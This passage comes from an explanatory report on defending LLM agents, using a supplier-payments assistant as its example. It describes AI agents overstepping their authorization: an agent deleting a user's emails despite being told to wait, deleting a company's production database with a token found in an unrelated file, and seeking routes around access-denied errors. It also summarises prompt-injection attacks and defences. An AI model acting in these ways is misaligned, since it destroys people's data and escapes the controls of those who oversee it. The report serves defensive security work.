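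The attacks are also outdated. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left AgentDojo out of their evaluation because frontier models now resist its injections without any defence. The loss of completed tasks is the more lasting finding, though later work has reduced the loss. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES and gave the agent the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human help and cut human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9, partly because the agent could ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each later call.

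They also object to how earlier studies measured the drawbacks of protecting an agent. Those studies compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one, which in practice would need a person to approve its consequential actions. The objection seems fair, at least for companies that supervise their agents.

### Recovering once the context is untrusted

Suppose the clerk reads the assistant's summary, phones the supplier on a number already on file, confirms the new account and types it into the same conversation. Her message is trusted, but the application still blocks the change because the context contains the supplier's mail. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never clear such a block, because each new item either leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive.

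Starting a new conversation would work, but everything else in the old one would be lost. Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, offers more selective remedies. When it blocks a call, it returns a list of permitted ways forward that the developers registered beforehand. An authority, which can be a person or a program, may approve that exact call, but this leaves the labels unchanged and does not permit the next call. Trusted code may produce a cleaned version of the data, for example with personal details removed. Or the agent may read the data in a temporary branch.

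A branch starts as a copy of the conversation with the same label. When it reads the untrusted mail, only the branch becomes untrusted. It can then return only values in a form fixed before it started, such as yes or no, a number within set limits or a choice from a list, but no free text. For the accounting assistant, a branch might return the invoice number and the category "change of account", which is enough to create a task for the clerk. A manipulated branch can still return a false value in the right form, so the developers have to decide whether to treat the result as trusted. Discarding the branch doesn't undo anything it did outside the conversation, such as sending an email.

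APPA checks both the current label and the label that a call would produce. This matters for tools that read and send data in one step. If a tool fetches a confidential ledger and emails it, the context contains nothing confidential before the call, and a check afterwards is too late to stop the email.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three 2026 models on a public benchmark and on 20 long corporate tasks of their own. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. APPA completed 64% to 77% of the public tasks and 87% to 91% of the corporate ones. Two configurations based on FIDES completed at most 46% of the corporate tasks and let through at least 26% of the attacks, but the researchers wrote those configurations themselves and left out rules that the tasks tested, such as those on exact recipients. Removing parts of APPA better measures what recovery adds. With one model, completion of the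 corporate tasks fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the list of remedies, and still no attack succeeded.

Many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. The text of a command doesn't reliably show which files it will open, so nobody can compute its labels in advance. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) monitors the command while it runs and combines the labels of every file it opens and every server it contacts. If a resulting file change or network request would break the policy, FLOWSH holds it for approval.

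The test of FLOWSH was harder than AgentDojo's. The agent ran on GPT-6.2 Sol, and the attacker was assumed to control everything the model generated once the malicious text had reached it, so the model's own resistance to injection made no difference. With no one available to approve anything, FLOWSH stopped all 40 attacks that reached the model and completed 58.8% of the runs on ordinary office tasks. A sandbox that allowed everything completed 94.1% of the runs and stopped no attacks.

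Nearly all of that loss came from tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data. FLOWSH completed 6 of these 27 runs, or 21 when an approver was available. The supplier-mail assistant belongs in this group. FLOWSH completed all 24 runs whose data was entirely trusted or entirely public. With an approver, it made 1.2 approval requests per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for the permissive sandbox when it had to ask about every call it couldn't guarantee. Kim and colleagues simulated an approver who never made a mistake, so these figures measure how often people would have to decide, but not how well they would do it.

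Part of the remaining burden comes from coarse tracking. FLOWSH counts any file a command opens as an influence, even if the command opens it after writing its output.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang et al., 2026) looks for a better action to run in place of a suspicious one. In the paper's example, the user names account B for an invoice payment, but a line in the invoice redirects the money to account C. PROVISO compares the proposed transfer to C with an alternative, such as a transfer to B or a refusal, and selects the one with the higher estimated value. On AgentDojo, with the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, it completed 85.4% of tasks under attack, and 0.28% of attacks succeeded.

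PROVISO tracks which text came from the user and which came from outside, but it learns from examples how much the difference matters, so it can't offer the guarantee of a label check. In the AgentDojo test, it also had to run both alternatives in a copy of the environment before choosing, which few companies could do for a bank transfer. Yan and colleagues trained it separately for each benchmark and did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it. For payments, it seems better suited to supplementing label checks than replacing them.

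### Who assigns the labels

All the guarantees above depend on someone supplying correct labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. According to Microsoft, GitHub's MCP server can label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible default, but an employee may have pasted a customer's bug report into a private repository, and the server would then label an outsider's text as trusted.

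Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that lack them. Developers have to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the tool's arguments to its results, and choose or write a policy. Applications can also guess labels from MCP's tool annotations, but the guesses share the weaknesses of those hints. *SPA* (2026), which concerns agents that keep working across many requests, notes that when developers write a separate policy for each tool, security depends on every policy being correct and complete. Adoption is at an early stage. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework. Support in GitHub's command-line assistant is experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

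Having a language model assign the labels would save work. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses a model for part of the labelling, so the labels can vary with the model's output. If the model reads an attacker's text in order to label it, the attacker may be able to influence the label. APPA's approach to unlabelled tools seems safer. It marks their results as "unknown", lets ordinary work continue, and blocks a sensitive call if no registered method can establish the missing label.

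Labels will tend to become laxer over time because of complaints. When a label is too strict, the application blocks legitimate payments and the clerks complain the same day, but a label that is too lax causes no trouble until someone steals money.

For example, a developer might label mail from known suppliers as trusted if the mail server verifies that it came from the supplier's domain. This would stop crude forgeries, but it would also give full trust to a criminal who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox.

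### Memory, summaries and copied text

Labels protect later actions only if they stay attached to the data. For example, the false note that someone had confirmed a supplier's new account by phone came from a fraudulent email. If the application stores only the note's words, it will trust the context that contains the note two weeks later. If it also stores the label, the note makes that context untrusted and the application stops the payment. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells monitoring for agents, describes a similar problem with calendars, in which an agent copies an injected instruction from an email into a meeting entry and a later session treats the entry as the user's own.

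FLOWSH addresses this for files by storing each label with the file, where later sessions can find it. When a command changes an existing file, FLOWSH joins the old label with the new one. The supplier record in the accounting system needs a label that is stored and updated in the same way.

Label tracking makes long-lived stores steadily less useful. A summary of forty emails carries the join of all forty labels, so it is untrusted and possibly readable only by the clerk, even if thirty-nine of the emails had no effect on it. A memory that stores such summaries will soon taint every session that loads it. Keeping separate notes for each supplier, each with its own label, would limit the spread.

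APPA did poorly on memory tasks, completing 71 of 150 runs on the public benchmark under standard instructions. A FIDES configuration that didn't check the path from memory to the user completed all 150. When the instructions encouraged the models to follow embedded commands, however, that missing check let 103 of 150 memory attacks through.

People can also remove labels without noticing. If the clerk copies an account number from the assistant's summary and pastes it into a new request, the application trusts the number by default because the request came from the clerk. The finance department's script also drops the labels when it loads numbers from the weekly summary. An application could compare numbers in a clerk's request with recent untrusted data and flag matches, but it can't follow text through every clipboard and spreadsheet.

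### Provenance, truth and authorization

A trusted label records where data came from. It doesn't establish that the data is true, or that anyone with the authority to do so has agreed to the action. The accounting example can produce most of the combinations:

| Case | Trusted source | Correct account | Authorized payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's mail asks for payment to a new account | No | No | No |
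| Supplier's genuine mail asks for payment to its new account | No | Yes | Not until the company agrees |
| Clerk mistypes an account number | Yes | No | Yes, but to a different account |
| Clerk asks which invoices are due, and the model pays one from company records | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows pass a trusted-action check. Costa and colleagues found a similar case in their tests. A user asked an agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent read the trusted amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions, classified a large transaction as suspicious, and changed the password. No policy blocked the change because the context was still trusted, but it was trusted only because the agent had skipped the relevant descriptions.

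Developers can catch some of these mistakes by tightening the policies. Kim and colleagues suggest removing the exception that lets a trusted context send confidential data to people who aren't on its list of readers. The application would then stop a model that picks the wrong recipient when no attacker is involved, but it would also request approval whenever a user deliberately shares something with a new person.

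Yan and colleagues count an action as acceptable only if the user or the deployment has authorized the operation and its target. Outside data may supply other details. In their invoice example, the agent may take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can name the recipient. An accounts department would want a stricter rule, since a supplier can inflate the amount as easily as it can change the bank account.

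A genuine change of bank account is hard to handle under any of these rules, because the new number has to come from outside the company. If an honest supplier and a thief both send mail from the same mailbox, no rule about labels can accept one and reject the other. The clerk can tell them apart only by checking something outside the mail, for instance by phoning the supplier on the number already on file.

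## How far instructions in the prompt limit what a model does

The easiest way to require that phone call is to write it into the assistant's instructions: "Never change a supplier's bank details until a clerk has confirmed the new account by phone." This needs no new code, and a current model will follow the rule most of the time. How reliably it does so depends on its training, the software around it and the rest of the context.

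### How models learn to rank messages

When an application turns its list of messages into one string, it surrounds each message with markers that record its role. Common roles are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool (whatever a tool call returned). Vendors train their models to give the most weight to system instructions, then to the developer's, then to the user's, and the least to text from tools. A supplier's email reaches the accounting assistant as the result of `read_mail`, so it has the lowest rank, and the model should treat any command in it as part of the email's content.

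Models learn this ranking by training on examples in which messages conflict, and are rewarded for following the higher-ranked one. OpenAI published scores for an older small model, GPT-5-Mini, before and after such training. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user messages, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. A measure of how much people liked its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Models therefore follow the ranking only to some degree, and training them to follow it better can make them worse in other ways.

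Even a perfect ranking would settle only conflicts between instructions. The fraudulent supplier could write, "Your colleague phoned us this morning and confirmed the new account." This falsely claims that the condition in the developer's rule has been met, but it doesn't contradict the rule, so a model could act on it while ranking every message correctly.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not an access control

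An access control is a mechanism that stops anyone without permission from doing a thing. The argument that a prompt rule doesn't qualify runs as follows:

1. Rules and data reach the model through the same channel.
2. No current model separates them with certainty.
3. An access control has to hold on bad inputs, including those that someone wrote to defeat it.
4. So a rule in the prompt is not an access control.

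Developer instructions and untrusted text share a channel even when the application uses role markers. The application can prevent text in an email from becoming a real marker, so outsiders can't forge a developer message. But the markers only show where a piece of text came from, and the model's training determines how much they influence it. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the action, which requires changing the architecture rather than the prompt.

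The claim that no model separates rules from data with certainty is based on test results. Those results have improved a great deal in 2026, and a future model could make the claim false.

Security differs from ordinary reliability in that it must hold on bad inputs. If a database account has no right to change supplier records, no wording in an email will let it change one. A prompt rule that works on 99.8% of test emails is useful, but it may not work as often on emails a thief writes to get around it.

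### Falling injection rates

Prompt injection is succeeding less often against OpenAI's newer models, so one might object that it is becoming rare enough to ignore. OpenAI trains and tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in August, compared with about 0.05% of direct ones. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. The success rate of indirect attacks therefore fell about eighteenfold in one generation, to 0.21%.

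These are averages over single attempts, and sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 3.77%,  n = 100   →   98%
p = 0.21%,  n = 100   →   19%
```

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attack that fails once on a given task will often fail again. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The formula would predict a near-certain breach within 20 attempts, but the breach rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A single percentage for a model can therefore mislead a developer whose feature works differently from the one tested.

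The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 curated attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate of 8.5% is still high for an assistant that can pay suppliers.

Other developers also report progress, but not always consistently. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. Both can be correct, since a model may improve on one test and get worse on another. PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in the result, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*.

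A second objection is that ordinary controls also fail, because access rules have bugs and administrators misconfigure them. This is true, and a small failure rate may be acceptable for an action that does little harm. But when code lets a wrong payment through, a developer can find the faulty line, fix it and show that the same input is now rejected. After a prompt injection, a developer can reword the prompt and check that the known attack no longer works, but can't show that a slightly different email would fail too.

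Code can't express some rules. "Don't promise a supplier anything we haven't agreed", for example, requires a judgment about meaning, so the prompt is a natural place for it. The argument against relying on prompts applies to rules that code can check, such as the one on bank details.

### What a confirmation rule achieves

OpenAI has measured how much one prompt rule helps. Its confirmation policy instructs the model to pause and get the user's approval before certain actions, such as making a purchase or sending some kinds of message. The company tested models with and without the policy in realistic workplace applications, on tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe route to completion. These are some of the rates of unwanted outcomes:

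| | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

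The policy prevented about four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions, so such a rule is worth including. It made less difference to Astra, which had less room for improvement and still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so everyday rates should be lower, but the model sometimes spent money without asking even though it had been trained to follow the policy and had it in its instructions.

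An error message may also fail to stop a model if the software leaves another route open. In another OpenAI test, models had just hit a restriction such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to get the same result in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the test without outside controls that might have stopped the workarounds.

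### Agents that go beyond what the user authorized

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure whether agents stay within a user's instructions when nothing in the software forces them to. Each task has an authorization contract:

```
A = (I, C, O)

I   the user's instruction, in ordinary language
C   criteria for completing the task
O   actions outside what the user authorized
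```

A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in *C*. It is out of authorization if the agent performs at least one action in *O*, whether or not any harm follows. The two are judged separately, so a run can complete the task and still exceed its authorization. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

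The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation. They ran each task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs the agent loop), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. In the sandbox, agents could take either the authorized or the unauthorized path. A simulated user replied only when the agent asked something, and refused any proposal that overstepped. Another model judged the runs, and a human annotator agreed with its judgments about authorization in 97 of 100 cases.

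Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. For some models, the rate varied with the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% exceeded the model's authorization. A developer who tests only whether the assistant pays the right invoices would miss these violations.

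More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more in all three harnesses, but none of the twelve individual comparisons was statistically significant.

In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of pressure, agents surprisingly overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%). Benign pressures included vague instructions, an out-of-scope item next to the relevant ones, and a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The comparison doesn't show that attackers are the smaller danger, because the injections were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep adjusting them. But a company that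 defends only against injection does nothing about a large source of unauthorized actions.

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and domain, with an odds ratio of 0.60. Asking may not have caused the difference, since the researchers didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask, and a model that asks may be more cautious anyway. The simulated user also never approved anything by mistake, unlike real people working through approval screens.

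Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations in which agents were already known to overstep, so the 19.2% failure rate doesn't measure ordinary use. It therefore doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. However, the benchmark may miss some unauthorized actions, because it counts only those listed in each contract. The study also limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, which leaves out the long sessions in which an agent may lose track of its instructions.

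### Coding agents and stated limits

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in agents that write and run code. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

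Qu and colleagues tested how much a written limit helps by running Claude Code on 76 pairs of scenarios that were identical except that one of each pair included a statement of what the user had authorized. With GLM-4.6 as the underlying model, Claude Code took an out-of-scope action in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% of runs without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%.

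This is good evidence for writing limits down. It also means that agents will look more careful in a benchmark that spells out the limits than they are for users who leave them out. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Qu and colleagues chose those 76 scenarios by hand, and when they varied the wording, files and distractions at random in their larger benchmark, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

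In the larger benchmark, which has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the surrounding software mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands did not complete fewer tasks, although Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out. Their automatic judge also flagged some harmless runs, all in one category, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

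*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark that generates scenarios to elicit such behaviour, found it in 19.51% of runs. This is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but probably by coincidence, since each figure depends on how tempting the benchmark's tasks are.

### The rule that dropped out of an inbox agent's context

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, despite an instruction to wait for her approval. She had tried it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble before connecting it to her main one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, ending her instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). When it started deleting emails, she typed several orders to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and stopped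 it there.

Yue's explanation is compaction. A model can take in only so much text, so when a session grows too long, the agent software replaces older messages with a shorter summary. Her main inbox held far more mail than her test inbox, which apparently triggered compaction, and the summary left out her rule. Tom's Hardware notes that she had given the rule in the main chat, so it was part of the text that compaction shortens.

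This is plausible, but other causes are possible. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and may have missed something. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said that it did and that it had violated the rule. That answer is weak evidence, because her question had just put the rule back into the context.

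Accounts of the damage differ as well. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that it tried to delete emails. Fortune (2026) reports that a speaker at a trade fair in March told the audience the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

If Yue is right about the cause, weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox never filled the context. A developer can reduce the risk by storing such rules outside the conversation and having the application add them to every call, so that they survive compaction. The model could still fail to follow them. It could also fail to follow "stop" typed into the chat, which is another message for it to interpret. Ending the program on the computer worked because it didn't depend on the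 model.

Losing the rule to compaction can't be the only reason agents overstep. One of the three harnesses in AuthorizationBench did no compaction, yet the overall rates of overstepping were similar in all three, between 18.1% and 19.7%.

### Change control for prompts, models and trimming

Software teams normally review a change to code, test it and record which version is running. They often skip these steps for prompts because prompts look like text rather than code. But adding one sentence to a prompt can change which payments an application makes, and so can switching to a new model or changing the rule for trimming the context.

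An instruction that suits one model may not suit the next. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared Anthropic's instructions for two successive versions of the same model. The older prompt discouraged bullet points in reports and explanations unless the user asked for them, and the newer one permits them wherever they help with clarity. That change concerned only formatting, but a rule about approvals can go out of date in the same way.

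Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to review instructions written for earlier models and to retest effort settings. In Anthropic's tests, the model still deliberated at medium effort and above when told to answer without deliberating. The guide also offers text that developers can add to urge the model to persist if it stops before the work is done. A developer who adds that text should retest every rule that requires the assistant to wait, because pressure to finish could plausibly weaken those rules.

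Switching models can undo a security gain even if the prompt stays the same. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a 2.87% failure rate for GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family. If the tests are comparable, a team that moved from Astra to GPT-6 Sol would let through about 14 times as many injected instructions. Vendors may also update a model after launch. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may reflect later versions of those models. Where a vendor offers a fixed version, an application with tools that move money should use it and switch versions only deliberately.

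The accounting team would therefore put the following under version control together:

- the system message, the tool descriptions and any stored rules
- the model version and its effort setting
- the harness version, with its settings for trimming and summarising

A change to any of them should trigger the same tests, including tempting tasks without an attacker, emails with injected instructions, and at least one session long enough to force compaction. The team should also plan for conversations already in progress, because an urgent correction to a payment rule may otherwise not reach them. With Claude Fable 5.2, changing the system message in a stored conversation can make the next request fail, so Anthropic advises developers to make such changes in new conversations or put the new instruction in the latest turn.

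Passing these tests proves less than passing a test of ordinary code, because the same model can behave differently on the next run. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 76 runs produced no violations, but the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate still extended to 4.8%. By the same formula, a team would need about 3,800 clean runs to lower that limit to 0.1%, and would have to repeat them after each change. A few lines of code can block every call to `update_bank_details` that lacks a recorded confirmation, even after the model changes.

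## Whose permissions an action uses

A call to `update_bank_details` succeeds only if the system that stores the supplier records accepts the call's credentials. A credential is something a program presents to prove who it is and what it may do, such as a password or a token (a string that a server issues and can later withdraw). Because the developer chooses each tool's credentials, those credentials limit the damage even when a thief fully controls the model's output through an email.

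### Access scope

A feature's access scope is the data and operations its credentials let it use. Fixed logic usually uses a small part of that scope. The supplier form might log in to the database with an account that could delete every table, but its code contains only two operations. The extra rights are a risk only if the code has a bug.

If a developer gives a model a tool that runs any database command through the same account, the model's output can exercise all of those rights. Even with narrower tools, such as the assistant's four, a series of ten calls has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, before counting the arguments. Most are harmless or pointless, but nobody can test them all. The agents in AuthorizationBench could exceed what their users had authorized only because the sandbox allowed it.

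### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about a compiler on a shared commercial computer. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

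A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority to carry out the wishes of another party who lacks that authority. In the accounting example, the assistant is the deputy. The supplier can't change the company's records, but the assistant can, and the supplier's text may determine what it changes.

How much harm this does depends on whose credentials the assistant uses. Suppose the company has 800 suppliers, and the clerk handles 60 of them and may schedule payments of up to 10,000 euros alone. A thief has taken over the mailbox of one supplier, S. Assume the worst about the model, which is that it generates any call the thief's email asks for, and suppose the tools accept any supplier and any mailbox. The developers could choose among these credentials:

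- A shared service account, which is one login that the application uses for every clerk.
- The clerk's full rights, which the assistant uses while she is signed in.
- A task token, which the application issues when the clerk asks to update S's record. It lasts ten minutes and permits only `update_bank_details`, and only for S.

| What the thief's email could achieve | Shared service account | Clerk's full rights | Task token |
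|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect future payments to S | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redirect payments to other suppliers | All 799 | The other 59 she handles | None |
| Schedule a payment | Any amount the account allows | Up to 10,000 euros each | No |
| Read other employees' mail | Yes | No | No |
| Make changes next week | Yes | Yes, if she is signed in | No |

The task token greatly limits the damage, but the thief can still steal the 4,200 euros because the token permits changing S's account. The developers can close this gap by tying the token to one account number as well and issuing it only after the clerk has confirmed that number by phone.

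The application also has to set the token's limits before the model reads the email. If the clerk asked only for a summary, a token that can read mail and save drafts is enough, and the thief's change fails. If the model can request more tokens after reading the email and gets them automatically, the email can influence what the assistant is allowed to do.

Running the assistant with the clerk's own rights prevents one employee from using it to reach another employee's data. A shared account allows this unless the application repeats every access rule in its own code. But the clerk's rights aren't always narrower than a service account's. If she uses a single login for accounting, personnel files and the company's shared documents, an assistant with all her rights can reach all three. The company also set those rights for a person who changes a few records a day, while an assistant could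 change 60 in a minute.

### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, covers these problems under the name excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused the model to go wrong, so it includes mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP traces the vulnerability to three causes, which often occur together.

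Excessive functionality means the tools can do things the task doesn't require. A developer who needs a tool to read documents may pick a ready-made one that can also delete them. A tool from an early trial may remain available after the team has replaced it. Open-ended tools, such as one that runs shell commands, are especially hard to restrict, so OWASP recommends building a tool for the specific job, such as writing a file.

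A tool has excessive permissions when its credentials give it more access than it needs. OWASP gives the example of a tool meant only to read a database, whose login can also insert, update and delete records. Another of its examples is a tool that fetches one user's documents through a shared, privileged service account with access to everyone's.

Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action runs without independent verification or approval, for example, when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

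OWASP describes an attack on a personal assistant that summarises mail. Its mail tool can also send messages, and a malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could remove the sending function, but a later update to the tool might restore it. Giving the assistant a login that can only read mail is a more durable fix, because it would block sending even then. Neither fix is possible when the task requires the dangerous operation. If the company wants its assistant to change bank details, it has to give the assistant that function and permission, and can reduce only the assistant's autonomy.

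### OWASP's 2026 ranking

The August 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks, moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept the first two places. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new edition lists the same three causes of excessive agency as before.

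Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied on expert judgment alone. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. The security company ReversingLabs reports that 6,639 of these records, or 86%, had enough detail for OWASP's classifiers to sort. The experts' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders gave the votes more weight so that one noisy year of data couldn't override the experts' judgment.

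The two sources disagreed sharply about prompt injection, which would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says few clear cases reach a public database because companies work hard to stop injections. This is plausible, but the count could also be low because successful injections are rare or because victims don't recognise them.

In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, says the match between the votes and the incidents is clearest for excessive agency. That makes it unlikely that the risk's rise is only a product of the new method.

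The ranking is reasonable evidence that excessive agency deserves attention early in a security review. It doesn't measure how likely a particular feature is to fail, because nobody has counted the features that ran without an incident. The categories also overlap. If instructions injected into an email lead an assistant to pay a thief, using permissions it never needed, the case fits both prompt injection and excessive agency. Ranks are also relative, so a risk can drop in the list while remaining just as dangerous. Improper output handling, for instance, dropped from fifth to tenth. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, attributes this to other risks becoming more urgent, not to improved safety.

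Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends read-only tools and requests made under the user's own scoped identity, along with a policy check and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems* that Wilson also works for Exabeam, a security company. Wilson's advice is still sound, provided that developers don't give that scoped identity all of the user's permissions.

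### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. The company's founder describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane).

The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but Railway didn't restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource, so this one could also delete production data. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted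 the volume and the backups stored on it in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

Other accounts differ on how the agent got its access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment, which sounds deliberate. The AI Incident Database refers to a "broadly scoped API token", which is consistent with Crane's account. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, names no credential and wrongly says Anthropic operates Cursor.

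Crane's account is first-hand and by far the most specific about the token, but it is an angry post by a customer who had already contacted lawyers, and it mostly blames Railway and Cursor. The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because PocketOS left the token in a file the agent could read, which gave the agent access to production whether or not anyone intended it.

All three of OWASP's causes were present. The agent had an open-ended tool for running commands, the token had far more rights than its purpose required, and the deletion ran without approval. Crane reports that Cursor's instructions and his own project's instructions both prohibited destructive actions. Mallett reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

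A token that worked only for domains would have turned the deletion into an error message. That might not have ended the matter, since the models in OpenAI's test sometimes looked for another route after an "access denied" error, and another file might have held another token. The access scope of an agent therefore includes every credential it can find. A developer can work it out like this:

```
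scope = everything the agent's own credentials allow
repeat until the scope stops growing:
    find every credential stored where the scope can read
    add everything that those credentials allow
```

The accounting assistant has no shell, but its mailbox may contain password-reset links and login codes. If the developers later add a tool that can open web addresses, the assistant may be able to use those links to enter other systems. Reviewers who check only the list of tools would miss this risk.

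Railway didn't offer tokens with narrower permissions, so PocketOS couldn't have used one. A customer in that position can write a small program that holds the powerful token and accepts only requests to change domains. The program has to run somewhere the agent can't read its files, or the agent could find the token there.

### Delegated identity for agents

Existing standards describe how to issue narrow credentials for services that support them. The most widely used is OAuth, which lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. A server issues the application a token, and the service that holds the data checks that token with each request.

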